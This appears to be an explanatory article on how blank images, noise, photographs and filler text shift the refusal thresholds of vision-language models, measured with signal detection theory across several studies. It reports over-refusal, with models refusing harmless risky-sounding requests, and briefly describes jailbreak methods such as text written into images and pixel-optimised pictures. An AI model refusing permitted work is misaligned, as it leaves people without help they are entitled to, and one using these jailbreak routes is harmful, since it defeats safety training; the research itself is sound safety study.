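# How task-irrelevant inputs change the safety behaviour of multimodal models

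## What is a task-irrelevant input, and how is a change in refusal measured?

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts other kinds of input besides text, usually images and sometimes sound. The most common type is the vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written request and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help and to answer everything else, so refusal should depend on what the user asks, but experiments show that it also depends on material irrelevant to the request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached an empty white picture to requests that never mention a picture. Most of the open models they tested then refused clearly more or clearly less often than with the text alone.

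### What counts as irrelevant

A task-irrelevant input is material that accompanies a request but neither changes what the request asks nor helps to answer it. The simplest example is a blank image; Zhang and colleagues used a white one of 1024 by 768 pixels. They also tried the same ordinary photograph with every request, a rotation of twenty everyday photographs, and, without an image, a neutral passage of filler text repeated 37 times before the request. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a picture of random noise. Traffic noise or music behind a spoken question can also be task-irrelevant. So can documents added to the prompt by retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for material the model can draw on but can return pages unrelated to the question. Much of the evidence about filler text and off-topic documents comes from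 models that take only text.

The definition excludes the best-known images from research on jailbreaks, which are inputs built to get around a model's refusals. Attackers have written a harmful request into a picture, paired a request with a photograph of the harmful thing it refers to, and adjusted an image's pixels step by step until the model complied. A picture with the request written in it contains the task. An optimised picture may look like static, but someone chose its pixels for their effect on the model, and noise is task-irrelevant here only if nobody has selected it for that effect.

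Whether an attachment is relevant depends on the request. Li and colleagues combined eight image conditions (no image, a blank, noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture and three styles of rendered text) with three kinds of query. One query asks for the steps of the activity shown in the image. With that query, a picture of harmful text contains the actual request, and the ten models they tested refused it between about 62% and 100% of the time. With an unrelated harmless question, the same picture is irrelevant to the task, but a model may still have reason to refuse because of the picture's content. The informative cases are therefore attachments with unobjectionable content, which gives no reason for refusal to change.

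A blank image adds an image to the conversation and also makes the input longer. To separate these two effects, experimenters use matched filler, which is neutral text with as many tokens as the image it replaces. A model may also use an input that the experimenter considers irrelevant. For example, it may work an unrelated photograph into its answer or treat it as a hint about the user's purpose. This is least likely with a blank image, so a blank image makes a better test than a photograph, even though real users rarely send one.

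### From pixels to a refusal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector of numbers. Images must also be converted into vectors. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes how Qwen3.8, a recent Chinese model, does this. Its vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. A stack of attention layers then combines information across patches, and a final step merges every block of two by two patches into one visual token. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 800 by 800 pixels becomes about 625 tokens.

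That count does not depend on what the picture shows. By the same arithmetic, a canvas of 1024 by 768 pixels yields 768 tokens whether it is plain white or shows a crowded street. The slightly older Qwen3-VL also compresses each two-by-two block into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and Zhang and colleagues counted 770 tokens for their blank canvas in four of its versions. Other designs fix the number of tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 turns every image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens. A single blank image can therefore be a much longer insertion for one model than for another.

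The visual tokens then go into the language model's context among the text tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which describes the Qwen 2.5 VL models, puts it plainly: the patch vectors enter the context like the embedding of any other token. From that point the language model processes picture and text with the same machinery, from left to right. At each layer it holds a hidden state, a vector of numbers, for every position in the input. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update of the hidden state *x* at position *i* in two steps, omitting some technical details:

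*x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)*

*new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)*

The attention step gathers information from other positions, and the MLP, a small neural network, transforms the result. Attention at position *i* covers only positions 1 to *i*, which is called causal attention, so the position of an attachment matters. An image placed after the request cannot alter the hidden states at the request's tokens. If the image comes first, the model processes every word of the request with the image already in context. Zhang and colleagues placed the image after the text in most of their tests, but before it for three models, Pixtral-12B and two versions of LLaVA-1.5.

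Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's message because it wraps each message in a template, a set of fixed markers that open the user's turn, close it and open the assistant's. The markers vary by model. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists several templates, including DeepSeek-7B-Chat's, which uses the name of the role and a colon, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's, which encloses the request between a pair of instruction markers. The closing tokens are the same for every request and carry no content of their own, but they are the last tokens the model processes before it generates its first word. Causal attention gives them access to everything before them, including the request and any picture.

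Research on text-only models suggests that these closing tokens strongly affect refusal. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that safety decisions in various models rely heavily on information gathered in the template region. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that follow the instruction. An attachment that leaves the request's hidden states unchanged could still affect the answer at these last positions.

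Developers add refusal late in training by fine-tuning a model that has already learned to predict text. They use either harmful requests paired with written refusals or reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people prefer. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) note that most written refusals consist of a stock apology followed by a reason. They argue that the model comes to associate the apology with the surface wording of harmful prompts, because the same apology follows many different ones. One Llama model trained this way refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, as well as how to blow up a house.

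Kim and Kim tested the idea by fine-tuning text-only base models on the same safety examples with parts of the refusals removed. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but risky-sounding prompts in a test called XSTest after training on the apology and reason together, and 71% after training on the reasons alone. It answered 2% of one set of harmful prompts in both cases, but on another set the share rose from 2% to 6% with the reasons alone. The study did not cover irrelevant attachments, but it shows that a model can learn to refuse because of features that have little to do with harm. Ordinary safety training does not guarantee that a model won't treat the presence of a picture as one of those features.

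### Why harmful requests alone are not enough

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests without a picture and 90% with one. It may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything, which would also increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Distinguishing these explanations requires the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) use terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. They call refusing a harmful request a hit and refusing a harmless one a false alarm.

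The harmless requests have to be ones that models sometimes refuse. Models almost never refuse everyday questions, so a set of those would show no change if a model became more lenient, and perhaps little if it became stricter. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a collection built for this purpose. Mixtral 8x7B, a lightly restricted model, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories such as violence and privacy, then rewrote each one as five prompts that sound risky but have a safe answer. Three other language models voted on the rewrites, and the roughly 80,000 that a majority judged safe were kept. *OR-Bench* also includes a hard subset that several of the largest or newest models had refused, and a separate set of harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

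Zhang and colleagues used 1,319 requests from the hard harmless set and 655 harmful ones. A typical harmless item asks how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. With text alone, refusal on the harmless set ranged from 3.5% to 87.4% across their tests, which left room for it to rise or fall. Another language model, called the judge, labelled each response as a direct refusal, an indirect refusal or an answer, and both kinds of refusal counted. Judges make mistakes, which matter when comparing whole evaluations. A model that stops refusing a harmful request may still give a useless or harmless reply, so a fall in refusals is an upper limit on what an attacker gains.

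The harmless set still contains some harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. The share could be higher in the hard set, since prompts that several models refuse are more likely to be harmful. These prompts affect the absolute level of over-refusal more than they affect a comparison of the same requests with and without a picture.

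Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on their harmful prompts and the hard harmless ones. Models that refused more harmful prompts mostly refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates. Much of the apparent difference in safety between models is therefore a difference in how readily they refuse.

### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory converts the two refusal rates into a separation, *d′*, and a criterion, *c*. It treats each request as having a score for how strongly it invites refusal, and the model as refusing whenever the score passes a cutoff. Scores for harmless requests form one bell curve, and scores for harmful requests form another that is further to the right but overlaps the first. The separation is the distance between the two peaks, and it measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.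 The criterion, which Zhang and colleagues call the refusal threshold, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The scores are a measurement device and need not exist inside the model, a caveat that Cacioli (2026) also makes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* when applying the theory to factual questions.

Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution: it converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. Then

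*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2*

*shift = −(c with the input − c without it)*

A high bar means few refusals, so *c* goes up as a model refuses less. The minus sign in the last line reverses this, so a positive shift means the model has become stricter and a negative shift means it has become looser. Because *z* is infinite at a refusal rate of exactly 0% or 100%, researchers first add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. A model that refuses all 655 harmful requests then has an *H* of 655.5/656, and *z(H)* is about 3.2. The correction makes almost no difference at moderate refusal rates.

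The "Clean" version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of two checkpoints released with the safety-training dataset VLGuard, is an unusually clear example. Zhang and colleagues measured the refusal rates and the resulting shift, and the intermediate steps follow from the formulas.

| | Text only | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, *H* | 61.8% | 29.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, *F* | 20.9% | 4.8% |
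| *z(H)* | +0.30 | −0.54 |
| *z(F)* | −0.81 | −1.66 |
| Separation, *d′* | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Threshold, *c* | +0.25 | +1.10 |

The shift is −(1.10 − 0.25) = −0.85. The bar has moved up by 0.85 standard deviations, while the two bell curves are as far apart as before. The blank picture made the model much less willing to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, but barely changed its ability to tell them apart. To estimate how much of the shift could be due to chance, Zhang and colleagues resampled the requests many times and recomputed the shift each time. They call a shift clear when the middle 95% of the results excludes zero, and here that range runs from −0.94 to −0.77.

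With a blank image added, the model answers roughly 210 more of the harmful requests and roughly 210 more of the harmless ones. An experiment that tested only one of these sets would find either weaker safety or less over-refusal, but not both. Subtracting one refusal rate from the other would also mislead, because the gap shrinks from 40.9 points to 24.5 even though the model hasn't become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal threshold has moved to a point where the model refuses few harmless requests, so that rate has little room left to fall.

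The same arithmetic can show that an intervention acts mostly on one quantity across many models. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions placed before the conversation, in text-only tests of 13 models. Average *c* was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was higher under the answering prompts in every model. Separation changed much less in relative terms, from 2.46 under the answering prompts to 2.25 under prompts that demanded evidence. The shift of 0.85 in the Clean checkpoint is more striking because a blank picture, unlike these system prompts, gives no instruction about refusing.

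The Clean checkpoint's *d′* of 1.1 is not directly comparable with the values for Gupta and Tanwisuth's models, which are about twice as high, because they used different requests. As they point out, *d′* depends on which requests are tested and how difficult they are. OR-Bench's hard set consists of prompts that other models had wrongly refused, so a low *d′* is expected there. Comparing the same model's results on the same requests with and without the attachment avoids this problem.

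The formulas also assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow normal curves with equal variance (the same spread). This may not always hold for language models. Cacioli compared the scores of wrong and right answers from three text models that answered factual questions, and estimated the ratio of the two spreads at 0.52 to 0.84, where 1 would mean equal spread. Those scores concern factual accuracy, not refusal, but a similar imbalance in refusal scores would distort the measured separation. Suppose the ratio were 0.6, with the harmful scores more widely spread, and only the bar moved, far enough to reduce the Clean checkpoint's harmless refusals from 20.9% to 4.8%. Harmful refusals would then fall to about 42%, not 29%, and the formula would show separation rising by about 0.34 although neither curve had moved. In the measured figures, *z(H)* and *z(F)* instead fall by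 almost the same amount, as equal spread predicts when only the bar moves. However, two points cannot rule out unequal spread, because unequal spread combined with a real loss of separation could produce the same numbers.

For this reason Zhang and colleagues add a check that does not rely on bell curves. Within each set, they count the requests that the model answered with text alone but refused with the picture (*a*) and the requests that it refused with text alone but answered with the picture (*b*). They then take the logarithm of (*a* + 0.5)/(*b* + 0.5). For the Clean checkpoint, this is −2.17 on harmless requests and −2.63 on harmful ones. So in the harmless set, about nine requests went from refusal to answer for each one that went from answer to refusal, and in the harmful set about fourteen did.

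## Does an image that carries no information change what a model refuses?

The Clean checkpoint is one of 22 settings in which Zhang and colleagues compared refusals with and without a blank image. The settings cover 17 openly released models from nine families, including Google's Gemma, Mistral's Pixtral, Xiaomi's MiMo and Alibaba's Qwen. Five of the models can write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers tested each of these with this reasoning mode off and on. They gave every model all 1,974 requests alone, with the blank image, with the single photograph, with the twenty photographs in rotation, and with filler text.

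The experimenters set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token at every step and leaves little randomness between runs. When they repeated the text-only and blank-image conditions in 15 settings that had shown a clear shift, the size of the shift changed by no more than 0.08.

### Stricter in some models, looser in others

The blank image clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings. Ten became stricter and seven became looser, with shifts from +0.76 in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking to −0.95 in MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning on. If blank images had no effect, 22 comparisons at the 95% level would produce about one clear shift by chance. Sixteen of the 17 shifts remain clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. The exception is Qwen3-VL-32B, whose shift of +0.09 was the smallest of the 17.

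Four models illustrate the range. The refusal rates are percentages, with text alone and then with the blank image.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Threshold shift | Change in separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0 → 74.1 | 90.1 → 96.8 | +0.73 | −0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 → 15.6 | 76.9 → 92.5 | +0.69 | +0.02 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6 → 4.2 | 48.2 → 23.8 | −0.29 | −0.75 |
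| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 43.6 → 20.2 | 93.9 → 69.6 | −0.85 | −0.36 |

With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B refuses about 450 more of the 1,319 harmless requests, the largest rise in any setting. MiMo-VL answers about 160 more of the 655 harmful requests. Gemma-3-12B refuses more harmful and harmless requests but separates the two as well as before, so it is the clearest case among the four models of a shift in the refusal threshold.

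Pixtral-12B behaves differently. With the picture attached, it became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by half, while its refusals of harmless requests rose slightly from 3.6%. Under the equal-variance model, a threshold shift alone that halved refusals of harmful requests would also have cut harmless refusals to about 0.7%, so the low starting rate does not explain the pattern.

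Most settings resemble Gemma more than Pixtral. The threshold moved further than the separation in 16 of the 22 settings. The separation showed no clear change in 11, fell in eight and rose in three. The paired counts, which do not assume bell curves, support the same reading. Refusals changed clearly on both request sets in 14 settings, of which eight refused more of both sets and six refused less of both. If a blank picture had made a model better at recognising harm, the model would have refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. No setting clearly did this. The closest was Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off, whose refusals of harmless requests fell from 81.4% to 71.1% while it still refused almost all of the harmful ones.

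The threshold shift was unclear in five settings, including Qwen3.8-27B, but in four of them refusals of harmless requests still changed clearly. An unclear shift therefore does not mean that the image had no effect. The fifth setting, GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off, hardly responded to the blank canvas but became looser by 0.38 with the single photograph and by 0.54 with the set of twenty.

Models from the same family can move in opposite directions. The Instruct edition of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter (+0.52), while the Thinking edition became looser (−0.54). InternVL3.5-8B became looser with reasoning off (−0.26) and stricter with it on (+0.15), although its weights are the same in both modes. The ten-to-seven split is therefore weak evidence about vision-language models in general. Nine of the 22 settings use Qwen models, and a different selection could easily have produced a different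 split.

Earlier studies each found the effect in only one direction. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) found that a blank image raised the share of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 1.9% to 56.9% on one set of harmful requests. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that blank images pushed the hidden states of two models towards those of safe requests. Both groups paired blank images only with harmful requests, and did so on early models with weak safety training on images. Their results fit the later measurements in which models refused less, but do not support a general rule that images weaken refusal. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ding and colleagues had already found an effect in the other direction, with a white image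 raising refusals of safe requests after safety training with VLGuard.

A language model decided what counted as a refusal in the 22 settings, so a biased judge could have produced the shifts. Zhang and colleagues relabelled the text-only and blank-image responses with a second model, Llama-3-70B. The two judges agreed on 95.3% of 85,927 responses, and the shifts computed from their labels correlated at 0.99. Sixteen settings showed a clear shift under both judges, and in each one the direction was the same under both. The judges used the same written rubric and could share a bias, but to explain the shifts, that bias would have to favour labelling responses with an image as refusals for some models and as answers for others.

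### Does it matter what the picture shows?

A model might react to a blank white image because such an image is unusual. Comparing it with the single photograph tests this. Across the 22 settings, the shifts caused by the two images had a correlation of +0.97, where +1 is a perfect correlation. The shifts were also similar in size. Ignoring direction, they averaged 0.42 for the blank image and 0.43 for the photograph.

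The set of twenty photographs makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of one photograph. The set's shifts correlated with those of the blank image at +0.93 and also averaged 0.43.

These correlations cover all the settings together, and in a few settings the content of the picture did matter. For example, MiMo-VL with reasoning off refused 69.6% of the harmful requests with the blank image and 87.5% with the photograph, compared with 93.9% with text alone. The two pictures had nearly the same effect on its responses to harmless requests.

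Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct shows another kind of exception. The blank image made it refuse more harmless requests and raised its refusals of harmful ones from 72.5% to 86.1%. The twenty photographs mostly made its refusals less accurate, lowering them to 69.2% for harmful requests and raising them from 8.6% to 15.4% for harmless ones.

The size of the image mattered less than its presence. A second run covered 17 of the settings, with image inputs ranging from 194 to 4,160 tokens. Qwen3-VL-2B shifted by +0.76 with an image of 194 tokens, by +0.74 with 770 and by +0.77 with 3,074. Twelve settings showed a clear shift and allowed an image smaller than the standard canvas. In 11 of these, the smallest image produced at least 77% of the shift seen with the standard canvas.

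More image input strengthened the effect in some models. MiMo-VL with reasoning off shifted by −0.74 with the smallest image and by −1.22 with the largest. Replacing the standard image with four small ones, with about as many tokens in total, shifted the same model by −1.26 and nearly doubled the shift in Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, from +0.63 to +1.24. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct changed little with the four images. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which the number of distinct image regions had no detectable effect, although other papers on jailbreaks have attributed weaker refusal to large numbers of distracting pictures.

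Changing the size or number of images never reversed the direction of the shift. Zhang and colleagues tried 54 combinations of setting and image input across the 15 settings in the second run that showed a clear shift, and all 54 moved the threshold the same way as the standard blank image had. The combinations reuse the same models and requests, so they amount to far fewer than 54 independent tests, but they do rule out that the direction depends on the canvas's particular dimensions.

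### Is it the image or the extra length?

In the second run, the experimenters also replaced each image with matched filler, placed before the request. In 11 of the 15 settings where the image clearly shifted the threshold, the filler did not reproduce the shift. In nine of these, the filler moved the threshold much less than the image did. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, shifted by +0.74 with the image and by −0.01 with the filler. In the other two, the filler and the image had opposite effects. GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on became looser with the image (−0.56) and stricter with the filler (+0.41), and Pixtral-12B did the same on a smaller scale (−0.30 and +0.10).

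In the four remaining settings, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image did, or further. The blank-image shifts come from the second run, so they can differ slightly from those of the first.

| Setting | Shift with blank image | Shift with matched filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.65 | +0.85 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning on | +0.17 | +0.36 |
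| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | −0.86 | −0.73 |

For these four models, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the image from that of added length. The result for Gemma-3-12B, which looked like the clearest example of a moving threshold, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of images in particular.

The filler came before the request and the image usually came after it, so the experimenters also tested filler after the request in the settings where the image came there. Twelve of those settings had a clear shift, and in ten of them the image moved the threshold clearly further than the filler did. The exceptions were MiMo-VL with reasoning off, where the two had about the same effect, and InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning on, where the filler had the larger effect. Length alone therefore does not explain the shift at the image's position in Gemma-3-12B or in InternVL3.5-8B with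 reasoning off. Both models still react strongly to neutral text before a request, which suggests that they are sensitive to more than images.

Two more of the 17 clear shifts lack this control because Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3-VL-32B were not part of the second run. In the first run, a fixed length of filler changed both models' refusals more than the blank image did. That leaves 11 settings in which the evidence suggests that the image itself caused the shift.

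Even in those 11, the filler matches the image only in length. Neutral prose has meaning and a white canvas does not, and visual tokens are vectors of a kind that no written word produces. The comparison therefore shows that length alone is not enough to cause the shift, but it does not identify which property of an image does.

### The case that the text decides

Before the blank-image results appeared, Li and colleagues had concluded that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They had given ten models 472 harmful requests, as well as ordinary questions, under each of the eight image conditions. The blank canvas measured 512 by 512 pixels.

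Changing the text affected refusal much more than adding a blank image did. With no image, the ten models refused between 0.9% and 6.1% of the ordinary questions and between 79.2% and 99.6% of the harmful requests. Changing the text from an ordinary question to a harmful request therefore raised refusal by 78 to 97 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding a blank image to a harmful request changed refusal by between −7.4 and +10 percentage points. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in all eight conditions.

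Harmful pictures had little influence too. When the experimenters attached one to an ordinary question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Experiments that disabled neurons inside the models supported this finding. Disabling a small group tied to refusing harmful text lowered refusal of harmful requests by 43 points on average, while disabling the few tied to harmful images changed it by about one point.

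The experiment's weakness is its choice of harmful requests. From 992 candidates, the experimenters kept those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so eight of the models already refused more than 90% of the set before any image was added. An image could hardly make those models stricter. Conversely, a model that refuses 2% of the ordinary questions cannot become noticeably less strict on them.

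Choosing requests by their text-only result also biases the comparison. If models had refused every request in the set without a picture, and adding one flipped the outcome of borderline requests at random, most flips would be from refusal to answer. The picture would then appear to weaken refusal even though it had no overall tendency to do so. Li and colleagues acknowledge the selection and limit their conclusions to requests of this kind.

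The hard harmless requests in the blank-image experiments come from the other end of the range, because Cui and colleagues kept only those that at least three models had refused. A slight change in a model's refusal threshold can therefore reverse its decision on hundreds of them.

### Six settings that both groups tested

The two studies share five checkpoints, one of them tested with reasoning both off and on, so their results can be compared directly. The percentages below are again for text alone and then for the blank image. The columns for the consensus set and the ordinary questions come from Li and colleagues, and the OR-Bench columns from Zhang and colleagues.

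| Setting | Harmful, consensus set | Harmful, OR-Bench | Harmless, ordinary questions | Harmless, OR-Bench hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 → 95.6 | 90.1 → 96.8 | 6.1 → 15.3 | 40.0 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 97.0 → 98.5 | 96.9 → 98.5 | 2.0 → 5.3 | 50.3 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 → 97.0 | 97.1 → 97.9 | 1.1 → 0.9 | 40.6 → 42.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 99.6 → 98.3 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 2.4 → 3.1 | 87.4 → 83.9 |
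| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 98.5 → 98.3 | 95.8 → 95.3 | 2.7 → 3.1 | 57.6 → 52.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | 92.3 → 91.2 | 95.4 → 89.6 | 3.0 → 3.3 | 31.5 → 27.8 |

On harmful requests, the change had the same direction in both studies for five of the six settings. The exception was Qwen3-VL-32B, which went down by 0.8 points in one study and up by 0.8 in the other. Some of this agreement is weak evidence, because a change of 0.2 points in a set of 472 is a single request. Stronger evidence comes from the three settings that changed clearly on the harmful OR-Bench requests (Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and InternVL3.5-8B), because each changed in the same direction on the consensus set.

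The results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. On harmful requests, both studies found nearly the same results, about 97% without the blank image and 98.5% with it. But adding the image raised the model's refusals of harmless requests that sound risky from half to more than three quarters, so the results on harmful requests alone understate the image's effect.

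The same effect appears in Li and colleagues' results when both kinds of request are considered. Applying the threshold formula to their published rates gives a shift of about +0.6 for Qwen3-VL-2B and +0.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, not far below the +0.73 and +0.52 that Zhang and colleagues measured. It also gives about +0.5 for Gemma-4-31B, which only Li and colleagues tested. A change of a few percentage points near 0% or 100% can reflect a considerable shift in the threshold, even though it looks negligible in a table. Li and colleagues noticed the change in Qwen3-VL-2B and suggested that visual tokens put that model into a stricter mode.

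The changes in the table are more comparable between the two studies than the levels are, because the studies judged refusals by different rules. Li and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o, to count a reply to a harmful request as a refusal if it only gave warnings or avoided the request. The judge in the other study followed the OR-Bench rules. Each study kept its rules the same with and without the image, so the difference in rules matters much less for the direction of a change.

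In the ten-model study, an ordinary photograph produced more refusals than the blank canvas in every model, on both harmful requests and ordinary questions, though sometimes by only a request or so. On ordinary questions, the refusal rate rose from 15.3% with the blank canvas to 37.1% with a photograph for Qwen3-VL-2B, and from 4.9% to 19.2% for Gemma-4-31B. This does not fit the idea that any image has about the same effect, although photographs had no such consistent extra effect in the blank-image experiments. One possible reason for the extra refusals is that a model treats the photograph as the subject of the question and replies that it cannot find the answer there, which a judge may count as a refusal.

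The harmfulness of the picture added much less. With a harmful picture, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 41.6% of the ordinary questions, only 4.5 points more than with a harmless photograph, and Gemma-4-31B refused slightly fewer than with the harmless photograph. This supports Li and colleagues' main point, that harm shown in an image has little effect on models, but not the wider claim that refusal is independent of whether an image is present.

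Zhang and colleagues call the conclusion about text incorrect, which is a stronger claim than their data support. In each of their 22 settings, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless text-only requests differed by more than the blank image changed either rate. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the difference was 50 points and the largest change was 34. The content of the text still influences refusal more than the presence of an image does, so it remains accurate to say that refusal depends "primarily" on text. However, the image decides the outcome for a large share of borderline requests, an effect that cannot be detected by testing only requests that models almost always refuse.

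On ordinary questions, the blank canvas changed refusal rates by at most 3.3 percentage points in nine of the ten models, so the large percentages from OR-Bench do not reflect a typical user's experience either. People whose legitimate questions sound dangerous, such as nurses asking about overdoses or shopkeepers asking about theft, are much more likely to notice the difference.

Both groups tested only open models, without the filters that companies may add. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested hosted models in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*. They found that a picture of an unrelated caption raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 62% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 22% to 79% in Gemini 2.0 Flash.

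## Do visual noise and background sound have the same effect?

Researchers use "noise" to mean either a picture of random pixels attached to a request that needs no picture, or interference, such as grain, added to a picture that already accompanies the request. Grain is task-irrelevant only if the request can be answered without the picture. If the user is asking about the picture, grain makes the task harder, and refusals may change because the model misreads the picture.

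### Random pixels beside a request

Li and colleagues tested eight image conditions, one of which was pure noise. They drew each pixel value at random around the middle of the brightness scale and attached the image to the same harmful requests and ordinary questions they used with the blank canvas.

The noise picture and the blank picture had nearly the same effect on how often models refused harmful requests. The two refusal rates differed by at most 2.1 percentage points in each of the ten models. Five models refused more often with the noise picture than with text alone, and five refused less often. The table gives refusal rates in percent for four of the ten models.

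| Model | Harmful: text, blank, noise | Ordinary: text, blank, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6, 95.6, 97.1 | 6.1, 15.3, 18.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5, 98.2, 98.9 | 1.8, 4.9, 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7, 85.2, 84.5 | 3.5, 4.9, 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 99.6, 98.3, 98.5 | 2.4, 3.1, 10.4 |

By the threshold formula, noise made Qwen3-VL-2B stricter by about 0.7 and Gemma-4-31B by about 0.6, both slightly more than the blank image did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused fewer harmful requests but more ordinary questions, so its threshold hardly moved and its separation fell from about 3.1 to 2.6. Some of that fall probably comes from how the experimenters selected the harmful requests.

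On ordinary questions, all ten models refused more often with noise than with either text alone or the blank canvas. In five of them, the refusal rate with noise was less than a percentage point above the rate with the blank. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-9B, which refused 10.4% of questions with noise, close to its 10.8% with an ordinary photograph and far above its 3.1% with the blank. One possible but untested explanation is that this model ignores an empty canvas but treats anything with visible texture as the subject of the question.

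Noise might have larger effects on borderline requests, but the blank-image experiments on OR-Bench did not include a noise picture.

### Grain over a picture that the request does not need

In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues compared five versions of each request: with its original picture, with a blank image, with the original picture plus Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve), with a written caption instead of the picture, and with no picture or caption. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a similar model, ShareGPT4V. One set of requests, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 malicious questions with harmless pictures that the questions do not depend on. The other consists of 330 jailbreak prompts, each of which the researchers matched with a related everyday photograph. A Llama model judged whether each answer was safe, and the table shows the percentage it judged unsafe.

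| Model and requests | Text only | Caption | Blank | Noisy picture | Original picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 1.9 | 5.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 0.7 | 1.3 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 31.8 |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 4.1 | 5.3 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreaks | 12.7 | 4.9 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 21.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, jailbreaks | 3.0 | 1.8 | 16.3 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
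| ShareGPT4V, jailbreaks | 10.2 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 19.3 |

Adding any picture made these models less safe, and the kind of picture mattered much less. On VLSafe, all three kinds raised the unsafe rate by at least 31 points over text alone, and they differed by less than 7 points. Adding noise to the original picture raised the unsafe rate in four of the six rows and lowered it in two. Captions raised the rate slightly on VLSafe and lowered it slightly on the jailbreaks, so describing the picture did not have the same effect as showing it.

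The weakness depended on the models' training. Liu and colleagues also tested versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B given safety training on VLGuard's pictures and requests. On VLSafe, these versions gave unsafe answers at most about 0.1% of the time with a blank or noisy picture. These tests, too, used only harmful requests, so over-refusal may have risen unnoticed.

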